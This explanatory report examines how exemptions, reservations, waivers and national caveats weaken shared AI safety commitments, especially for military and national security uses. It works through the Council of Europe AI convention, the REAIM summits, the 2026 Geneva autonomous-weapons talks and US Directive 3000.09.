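# Local exemptions and national caveats in shared AI safety standards

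## What are exemptions, reservations and national caveats?

Exemptions, reservations and national caveats let a state or an organisation join a common commitment without accepting all of it. They have a long history in treaties and military alliances, and they now appear in agreements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for military and national security uses.

Exemptions, reservations and national caveats can make it hard to know what a state has committed to do. Suppose two states adopt a rule that every powerful AI system must pass a safety test before it is put into use, and that each adopter must report on its compliance once a year. In the first year each state puts 20 of these systems into use, five of them in its defence ministry. State A tests all 20. State B has exempted its defence ministry and tests only the other 15. Both states report full compliance, and both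 reports are accurate, because State B broke no rule it had accepted. Someone who has only the two reports cannot tell that a quarter of State B's systems went into use untested.

### Standards and their core

The testing rule is a *standard*, which is a shared set of binding or voluntary requirements that several states or organisations say they will follow. The *core* of a standard is the set of requirements it needs to serve its purpose. Here the core is that the test comes before use, and the annual report's due date is not part of it. An *override mechanism* is any rule that lets an adopter drop or change a requirement while still counting as an adopter, such as State B's exemption for its defence ministry.

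How an override works depends on the kind of standard. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Parties must carry out a treaty in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it, so a state that doesn't want to be bound by part of a treaty needs a legal way to exempt itself.

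Governments use political declarations, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, to announce intentions without binding themselves in law. A signatory can therefore leave out its armed forces without using a legal device such as a reservation, and there may be no written record that it has done so. Standards bodies write technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies adopt these by choice unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

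### Overrides in the text of a standard

A *scope exclusion* is a clause that places a whole field outside the standard for everyone. The Council of Europe's (2024) Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes matters of national defence. The European Commission (2025) links this to the Council of Europe's Statute, so the exclusion reflects the organisation's mandate and may not have come from bargaining over AI. The European Union's AI Act has a similar clause. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators agreed late in the process to exclude AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

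The Council of Europe's convention treats national security differently from defence. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The condition makes the exemption somewhat narrower than that, although the convention article containing it does not assign anyone to check whether a party complies.

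A *self-judging exception* goes further by letting the state that invokes it decide alone whether its conditions are met. It usually contains a phrase such as "as it deems necessary". *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, points to those words in Article V of NATO's founding treaty, which requires each ally to help an ally under attack but lets it choose what help to give. Article V is a duty and not an exception, but the same words in a security exception to the testing rule would let State B alone decide which of its systems were security matters.

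An *interoperability clause* is a treaty provision that lets parties operate with allies that are not bound by it. For example, Article 21 of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties to join military operations with states that still use those weapons.

### Overrides for a single adopter

A *reservation* is a statement a state makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some provisions for itself. For example, the United Nations lists a reservation by Armenia, dated July 2006, stating that it does not consider itself bound by the Vienna Convention's article on settling disputes (Article 66). Reservations differ from most other overrides in when they can be made. Under the Centre for International Law's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), an unofficial copy of guidelines by the UN's International Law Commission, a state that has already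 joined a treaty cannot add a reservation unless the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it.

Under treaty law, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's *object and purpose*, meaning what the treaty is for. Under Article 1 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, its purpose is to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

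Other parties can answer a reservation with an *objection*, a formal statement that they do not accept it. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on the condition that no dispute involving it could go to the International Court of Justice without its specific consent, and the United Kingdom objected. *Severance* means striking out an invalid reservation while holding the state to the whole treaty. The European Court of Human Rights did this to Switzerland in the Belilos case of 1988, and Switzerland stayed in the treaty.

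Governments and companies also need *waivers* for everyday administration. A waiver is permission from a named authority to skip a requirement in a particular case. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum to US agencies, set up a system similar to the invented testing rule. It required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement but had to release the waiver publicly, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

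*Tailoring* is choosing which of a standard's requirements apply to a particular system or deployment. An organisation might run the full set of tests on a system that controls a power station and only a few on one that sorts its post. The Council of Europe's convention similarly requires parties to grade their measures by how severe and how probable the harm is.

### How caveats differ from exemptions

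A *national caveat* is a limit a government places on what its forces may do under a multinational command. Typical instructions, according to Saideman and Auerswald, are to stay out of a certain area or not to fire unless fired upon. In NATO operations, an officer in each national contingent holds its "red card" and can tell the multinational command that the country will not take part in an operation. *NATO at War* (2014) recounts that caveats kept nearby NATO forces from going to help Norwegian troops who came under attack in the Afghan city of Meymana in 2006.

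Caveats usually restrict what a state's forces will do, while exemptions usually release a state from a duty. For example, State B could issue a caveat forbidding its troops to act on targets that an ally's AI system has picked out. Its forces would then do less than the coalition's commander might want. State B's exemption from testing, by contrast, lets its defence ministry do more than the standard would otherwise allow. A caveat can be stricter than the common rule, so the two may have opposite effects on safety.

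But they have the same effect on the meaning of the commitment. A commander who counts State B's battalion as available for every task makes much the same mistake as an observer who counts State B among the states that test all their powerful AI systems. Both count the adopters correctly but overestimate how much conduct the adopters share.

### Five questions to ask of any override

The names of these mechanisms are a poor guide to how much each one takes out of a standard. A narrow reservation can matter less than a generous waiver. Five questions get closer to the answer, and treaty reservations show how they work:

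- Who decides? The reserving state drafts its own reservation and needs nobody's permission to submit it.
- Which requirements can the adopter drop? A reserving state can drop any that the treaty does not protect, provided that the reservation is compatible with the object and purpose.
- Must the adopter tell others? Yes. The Centre for International Law's guide requires a state to send its reservation in writing to the other parties and to states entitled to join. It should also give reasons as far as possible.
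- Can anyone review the decision? Other parties, courts and treaty monitoring bodies can each assess whether a reservation is permissible, within the limits of their powers.
- When does it end? Usually when the reserving state withdraws it, which may be never.

The drafters of the testing rule might write two overrides into it. One is a blanket exclusion for defence. The other is a waiver under which a national testing authority may let one named system go into use untested for up to 90 days, but must notify the other adopters each time.

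| Question | Blanket defence exclusion | 90-day notified waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The drafters, once; after that, in practice, each defence ministry | The testing authority, system by system |
| Which requirements can the adopter drop? | All of them | Only the timing of the test |
| Must the adopter tell others? | No; the exclusion is public but its uses are not | Yes, for every waiver |
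| Can anyone review the decision? | Hardly, since there is no separate decision to review | Other adopters can question it, but can overturn it only if the rule gives them that power |
| When does it end? | When the adopters amend the rule | After 90 days, unless the authority can renew it |

The last row matters because renewals can greatly extend untested use. If State B's five military systems run untested for a full year, that makes 1,825 days of untested use. One waiver for each system would reduce the total to 450 days. But if the authority can renew waivers, and does so three times for every system, the total rises to 1,800 days, and the waivers have nearly the same effect as an exclusion but require more paperwork.

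The waiver also has a weakness that the exclusion lacks, because it obliges State B to tell foreign governments which military systems it is rushing into service. A ministry that wants to keep a system secret may refuse to apply for a waiver, and must then either delay the system until it has been tested or ignore the rule.

Civilian law already has something like the 90-day waiver. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, allows a national authority to approve a specific high-risk system before the required assessment is complete. The authority needs exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, and the approval lasts for a limited period while the assessment goes ahead.

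### How an override could damage a standard

Lost coverage is the most direct harm. Five of State B's 20 systems go untested, so any dangers that testing would have caught remain when those systems go into use. An exemption can also cover more systems than its drafters intended, because its limits are often unclear. Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which the AI Act excludes, is difficult to distinguish from public security in practice. Opinio Juris argues that unclear scope makes the law less certain and predictable and puts the overall aim of the Council of Europe's convention at risk, especially because private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

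Other states may also copy an override. If State A pays to test its military systems and waits for the results while State B does neither, State A has a reason to claim the same exemption. Treaty law allows a limited form of this response. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a reservation that takes effect between two parties changes the obligation for both of them to the same extent. This works for a promise to admit each other's inspectors but not for a safety test, because State A cannot leave a system untested only in its dealings with State B. State A must either keep testing or seek its own exemption.

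The evidence that governments copy one another's caveats is weaker than the argument for expecting it. *Fighting against allies* (2014), a Massey University study of NATO's force in Afghanistan, describes caveats as increasingly common over the previous twenty years. This is consistent with imitation, but the increase could have other causes. Saideman and Auerswald attribute caveats mainly to domestic politics, and expect coalition governments to attach more of them because more parties have to agree before troops can be sent.

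Overrides also reduce trust in reported compliance. Once State A learns what State B's report left out, it has reason to doubt B's next report, and perhaps also the report of a third state that has exempted nothing. How much trust is lost probably depends on whether other states knew about the override, since a reader can allow for a declared exemption. Governments routinely notify their allies of official caveats, but Saideman and Auerswald found that unofficial ones sometimes became known only when events exposed them, and more than one senior commander called these "insidious".

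### How an override could help

A standard with no override can fit real conditions badly. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the AI Act's early-approval rule on the grounds that fast access to a new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety. If a river is about to flood a town and testing a new forecasting system takes six weeks, officials bound by a rigid rule must either break it or do without the forecast.

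Military systems raise a different problem, because a civilian test might fail any system that helps plan an attack, even if an army bought it for that purpose. This is a reason to give the army a different test. It is a reason to exempt the army from testing only if nobody can design a suitable test.

Exemptions may also widen membership. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions in the Council of Europe's treaty as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". This is a journalist's summary, not a record of what any government threatened to do, but it is plausible. A state that will not subject its defence ministry to an outside rule may still accept the rule for everything else.

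The testing rule illustrates how many more members a defence exclusion would have to attract. Suppose that 15 states would join without the exclusion and each would test all 20 of its systems, making 300 tests a year. With the exclusion, each member leaves out its five military systems and tests only 15, so it takes 20 members to reach 300. The exclusion therefore increases the number of tests only if it raises membership by more than a third. But this calculation assumes that every system is equally dangerous. If most of the danger lies in the military systems, even doubling the membership might not make up for leaving them out. If the states that join because of the exclusion build the most powerful civilian systems, two or three of them might be enough.

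## Where do international AI commitments exempt military and security uses?

Most international AI commitments either exclude armed forces or cover them only with non-binding promises. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes them, and its article on scope (Article 3) contains several exemptions.

### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe's convention requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation, counts any public body at any level as a public authority, and a company under contract to such a body as acting on its behalf. Read alone, paragraph 1(a) would therefore cover an army and the firm that builds its targeting software.

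Paragraph 2 lets each party exempt national security activities. The exemption applies no matter who carries out the activity, so it also covers private companies.

The exemption applies only to activities that respect international law and democratic institutions. Under the explanatory report, an activity that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. But states usually have these duties already under other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. An intelligence agency that relies on paragraph 2 therefore keeps its existing human rights duties but is exempt from what the AI convention adds, such as transparency and oversight measures designed for AI systems.

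The exemption applies only as far as an activity relates to national security. Suppose a government buys one face-recognition system for its police and its counter-intelligence service. The police must follow the convention when they use the system to look for burglars, but the counter-intelligence service need not when it looks for foreign agents. The answer is less clear if the police use the system to investigate a bomb plot, because under the explanatory report the convention covers ordinary policing, including policing of threats to public security, only where national security is not at stake.

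Paragraph 2 does not expressly let each government decide for itself whether the exception applies, so another party could dispute a government's reading through negotiation or in the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members. That party would first have to find out about the case, however, and Article 24 requires parties to report on how they carry out paragraph 1 of Article 3 but not on their use of paragraph 2.

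Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption mostly postpones the duties, because according to the explanatory report, a system that comes out of such research must in principle comply once it is available, including in how it was designed and developed.

Paragraph 4 excludes national defence without conditions. International law still governs military uses of AI, as the explanatory report notes, but the convention adds no rules of its own. Paragraph 4 also gives parties less choice than paragraph 2, under which a government may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. A government cannot bring its army under the convention, because national defence is outside the treaty's scope. Changing that would require an amendment, which under Article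 28 takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

The EU has treated the two exemptions almost alike. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the convention for the EU, describes national security activities as "excluded from the scope", although paragraph 2 only makes coverage optional. It also tells the European Commission, which represents the EU in the Conference of the Parties, not to discuss those activities there. The Council's reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. But under the same decision, only the EU is to join the convention, not its 27 members. France, for example, is therefore not a party, even though it has authority over the French intelligence services and the EU does not.

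### How parties can differ without reservations

Article 34 allows only one reservation, which lets federal states take on the convention's duties in a way that fits the division of powers between their central government and their regions. The central government must still apply the convention in full. If the United States ratified with this reservation, federal agencies would have to comply, but the federal government might only have to recommend the convention's provisions to the states on matters they control.

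A ban on reservations stops a state from writing its own exemption when it joins a treaty, but the drafters can still include choices in the text, and the Council of Europe's drafters included several. Besides the option on national security, a party can specify the territories to which the convention applies. EU rules take precedence in dealings among EU members and other parties bound by those rules, as long as this does not harm the convention's object and purpose.

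Parties have the most choice over how to treat private companies that are not working for a public authority. Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks from these companies' AI activities and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the convention's main principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to the companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report allows administrative and even voluntary measures for this purpose. Either way, a party may not cut back its existing international duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

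A party can amend its declaration at any time, which makes a declaration more flexible than a reservation. The Council of Europe's Secretary General sends each declaration to the other parties, but a government can use the national security option without filing anything. If the drafters had left out that option and allowed reservations, a government that wanted to exempt its intelligence agencies would have had to say so in writing, and other parties could have objected.

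By October 2026 the Council of Europe convention had 21 signatories, three of which had made declarations:

- Norway declared in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025. It also declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains full control.
- The EU declared in May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through its AI Act, which has a military and national security exclusion of its own.

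A company could therefore face the convention's principles as law in Norway and as a voluntary code in Ukraine, and both countries would be in full compliance. This may not happen, since Ukraine's declaration does not name the measures it will take.

The convention does not bind anyone yet, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026, and in October that was still the only ratification. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members. Because the EU's own members are not joining separately, the likely candidates are the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine.

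The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would start to bind its parties on 1 May.

### The UN's civilian bodies and the Political Declaration

Governments at the United Nations handle civilian and military AI in separate forums. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, so no state has to claim an exemption for military AI.

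This scope exclusion limits shared knowledge but does not release anyone from a duty, because neither body can impose rules on states. If the same AI model gives unreliable advice in hospitals and in army headquarters, the panel can assess only the evidence from hospitals. Some of that evidence will still be useful to armies, because a model's weaknesses often carry over from one use to another. It will be less useful for understanding problems that arise only in war, such as an enemy's attempts to deceive the system.

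The General Assembly discusses military AI separately from civilian AI. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The second called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Because the tracks are separate, a government can support the civilian work and hold back on the military work. All the nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

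The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is entirely about armed forces, so excluding defence from its scope would make no sense. States that endorse it say they will test their military AI systems, review whether their use is lawful, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the declaration is not legally binding, so a defence ministry that skips a test breaks only a political promise and needs no waiver from outside its government.

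The February version of the declaration called on states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version, which the United States and other states endorsed that November, omitted this. The omission works much like an exemption for nuclear-armed states, but it removes the commitment for every state and leaves no list of the governments that wanted it removed.

### Three summits on military AI

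A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, dropped the same subject. Each summit produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse. RSIS gives the endorsement figures for all three, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, has a later list of endorsements for the third.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
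|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 in February, 45 by July | No | No |

The third document, *Pathways to Action*, includes only two of the five core recommendations that the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body, made in September 2025, according to RSIS. The first is that states base military AI on ethical principles and international law. The second is that they adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility for AI systems. Because each government writes its own policy, states can endorse the second recommendation while defining human responsibility differently.

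The three missing recommendations were a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It attributes the other two omissions to the cost of running new international bodies.

If the omissions were meant to attract more states, they did not succeed in 2026. Of the 85 states that attended the summit, 40 had endorsed the document by late February. About five more joined later, none of them a military power on the scale of the United States or China. The omission on nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the support of France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and endorsed the document. But the result is poor evidence about the effect of weaker wording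 in general, because a stronger document might have attracted even fewer states. RSIS links the fall in support to worsening US relations with both China and Europe, and to a delay to the summit during which governments lost momentum.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

In November 2026, governments at a conference in Geneva weakened a common text line by line. They were reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many parties wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the parties decide by consensus,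 so any one of them can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed during the week. The starting proposal, backed by a clear majority, was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.

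At about two in the morning, the text still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. Løvold plainly sympathizes with the states that wanted a treaty, and this last stage was held behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to which word rests partly on what delegates said afterwards. The outcome is not in doubt. As Jurist also reports, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will decide whether it should be binding only after the group has a draft.

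The verb changed from "negotiate", which would have committed governments to bargain over an agreement, to "elaborate", which commits them to develop a text whose status they can dispute later. The new wording is still a small advance on the group's 2023 mandate, reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, which told the experts to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. They now have to produce the instrument itself. This gives some support to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, who defended the result as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious, because those words described what the instrument would do. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

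The United States and Russia argued for the weaker text for different reasons. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) puts both among the countries that have the technology and are reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

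The United States and Russia could have avoided being bound without an exemption. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts, so they could have let the majority negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. They may have expected a strong protocol to put pressure on them even if they did not join, since other governments and the public could hold them to a rule that most states had accepted. This is a guess about their motives, but it would explain why a state might prefer weaker rules for everyone to an exemption for itself.

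The invented testing rule from the previous section shows the difference. With an exemption for State B's defence ministry, the rule still requires tests on 35 of the two states' 40 systems. If State B instead persuades everyone to replace "must test" with "should consider testing", the rule requires no tests. State A may keep testing its 20 systems, but it can no longer cite a duty from which State B is exempt.

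A diluted text has an advantage over a hidden exemption, because anyone who reads it can see how little the states have promised. Dilution can also keep powerful states in a process that might later produce something stronger, which is roughly the Swiss argument. But under consensus rules, the states that weakened the text in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere.

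### A spoken understanding and a proposed compact

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent's interview with CNBC and does not cite a written agreement.

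China's official news agency described the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The public evidence suggests an oral understanding that one side has described in detail, though the governments may have an unpublished text.

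Bessent's description leaves the scope open because he stated the rule in three different ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. If an officer approved the start of an operation in which drones then chose 300 targets without further human input, the operation would satisfy the third version but break the first. Whether it satisfied the second would depend on whether each strike counted as a major action, and no one has said who decides that. Unless the two governments agree on a definition of "major", each can apply its own, much as it could under a self-judging exception.

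*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in September to set up a line of communication for AI incidents. The two governments could use it to ask each other about such cases, and it could help after an accident, but it would not by itself show whether either side had kept a human involved.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. They leave open whether the compact would apply to armed forces. Governments could probably accept a general statement about human oversight of weapons more easily than independent checks on them,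 which would mean showing secret systems to outsiders.

The table applies the five questions from the previous section to each instrument. Where an instrument has no formal exemption, the answers describe how a state can avoid its requirements.

| Instrument | Who decides? | Which requirements can the adopter drop? | Must the adopter tell others? | Can anyone review the decision? | When does it end? |
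|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention: national security | Each party | All of the convention's, but no duties under other international law | No | Other parties can raise a dispute, if they learn of the case | When the party chooses |
| Council of Europe convention: national defence | The drafters, once | All | No | Only a dispute over what counts as defence | When every party accepts an amendment |
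| Council of Europe convention: private actors | Each party | Direct application of Chapters II to VI, if it takes other appropriate measures | Yes, by declaration | Other parties, through the Conference of the Parties | When the party amends its declaration |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The General Assembly | None, since there are no duties; military AI is off the agenda | No | The General Assembly can revisit the mandate | When the General Assembly changes the mandate |
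| Political Declaration on military AI | Each endorsing state | Any, at a political cost | No | No formal body | No set end |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* | Each state, by endorsing or not and through its national policies | Any, at a political cost | No | No formal body | No set end |
| Conventional weapons mandate | All parties, by consensus | None yet, since there are no rules on autonomous weapons | Does not arise | Any party can block a change | The mandate runs to the end of 2028 |
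| Trump–Xi understanding | Apparently each government | Human involvement in actions it does not consider major | No known duty | No known procedure | Unknown |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Independent checks are among the proposed subjects | Not settled |

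## Who can waive military AI rules inside a government or company?

In the United States, a single official can waive the Pentagon's senior review of an autonomous weapon, and Congress may not learn of the waiver until 30 days later. Companies that sell AI to armed forces also have their own rules and ways of setting them aside. In 2026, a dispute over whose rules should prevail reached the courts.

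### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a November 2012 version. The department now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

An autonomous weapon, one that selects its own targets, normally needs approval twice. Before formal development starts, three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior US military officer. They check the design, including whether the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces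 the research under secretary, and the new group checks that realistic tests have taken place, that operators can understand the system and switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles
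- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision therefore needs no senior review, but a drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them without human approval does. Software that studies images and recommends targets to an officer may fall outside the directive, because the directive covers only weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

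How the department classifies a weapon can matter more than any waiver. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy. These weapons are exempt because of instructions to troops, not because of any technical limit. The directive provides some protection against abuse. Officials should document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need approval to use it in ways the exemption doesn't cover.

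### The waiver for urgent military need

The directive lets any of the four senior officials involved ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". It does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the deputy secretary to tell anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

The waiver removes only the two approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review. Suppose the army wants to send the tank-hunting drone to a war in three weeks. With a waiver, it must still test the drone, but it no longer has to convince three senior officials that the tests were good enough. That decision would then likely fall to the people who want to use the drone.

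The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot end it by reissuing the directive under another number.

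The committees cannot block a waiver under this law, and they are notified only of waivers. If the department classes a weapon as exempt, or rewrites the directive so that fewer weapons need a review, there is no waiver to report. The law also has no provision for notifying allies or other governments.

Little is known about how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. If the first explanation is right, the exemptions were almost the only reason no weapon needed the review. The 2019 statement may be out of date, because military use of drones has grown greatly since then.

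Staff can also depart from a rule without a waiver. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials said the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. An unrecorded departure like this is worse for an outside observer than a waiver because there is no decision the observer could ask to see.

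### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the latest version known to be public is the 2023 text.

The order worried some members of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

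The yearly review could close gaps in the directive's definitions. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle, and the technology has changed a great deal since 2012. But the department could also use the review to loosen its own rule each year, which would leave it with less need to ask for waivers. Congress would then receive fewer notices even though no weapon had gone through a stricter check.

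A statute would be harder to waive. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If Congress enacts it, the deputy secretary could waive it only as far as the law allows.

### What replaced the October 2024 framework

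The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also called NSM-25, applied to both military and intelligence work. It required any use of AI to respect human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. The Biden administration put the detailed rules in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

The framework prohibited certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required safeguards, including testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard, but not a prohibition, for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

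NSPM-11 ended these arrangements with a sentence that rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The sentence does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly covers it, because the Biden administration wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25.

The White House memorandum gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. It asked them to keep the policy as close as appropriate to the civilian rules of April 2025, which require agencies to publish their waivers. The old framework lapsed immediately, leaving agencies without a replacement for up to 90 days, although the Constitution, statutes and their own directives still bound them.

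The two administrations disagree about what the older rules achieved. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. NSPM-11 does prohibit agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it holds commanders accountable. But its surveillance rule mostly repeats existing law, whereas the 2024 framework named practices that agencies had to avoid.

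### British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main AI rules, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. They are departmental policy, like Directive 3000.09, so the ministry can change them without asking Parliament. They cover military AI in general, not only weapons, and make a named senior officer in each main part of the ministry responsible for applying them. For weapons that select and attack targets, British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

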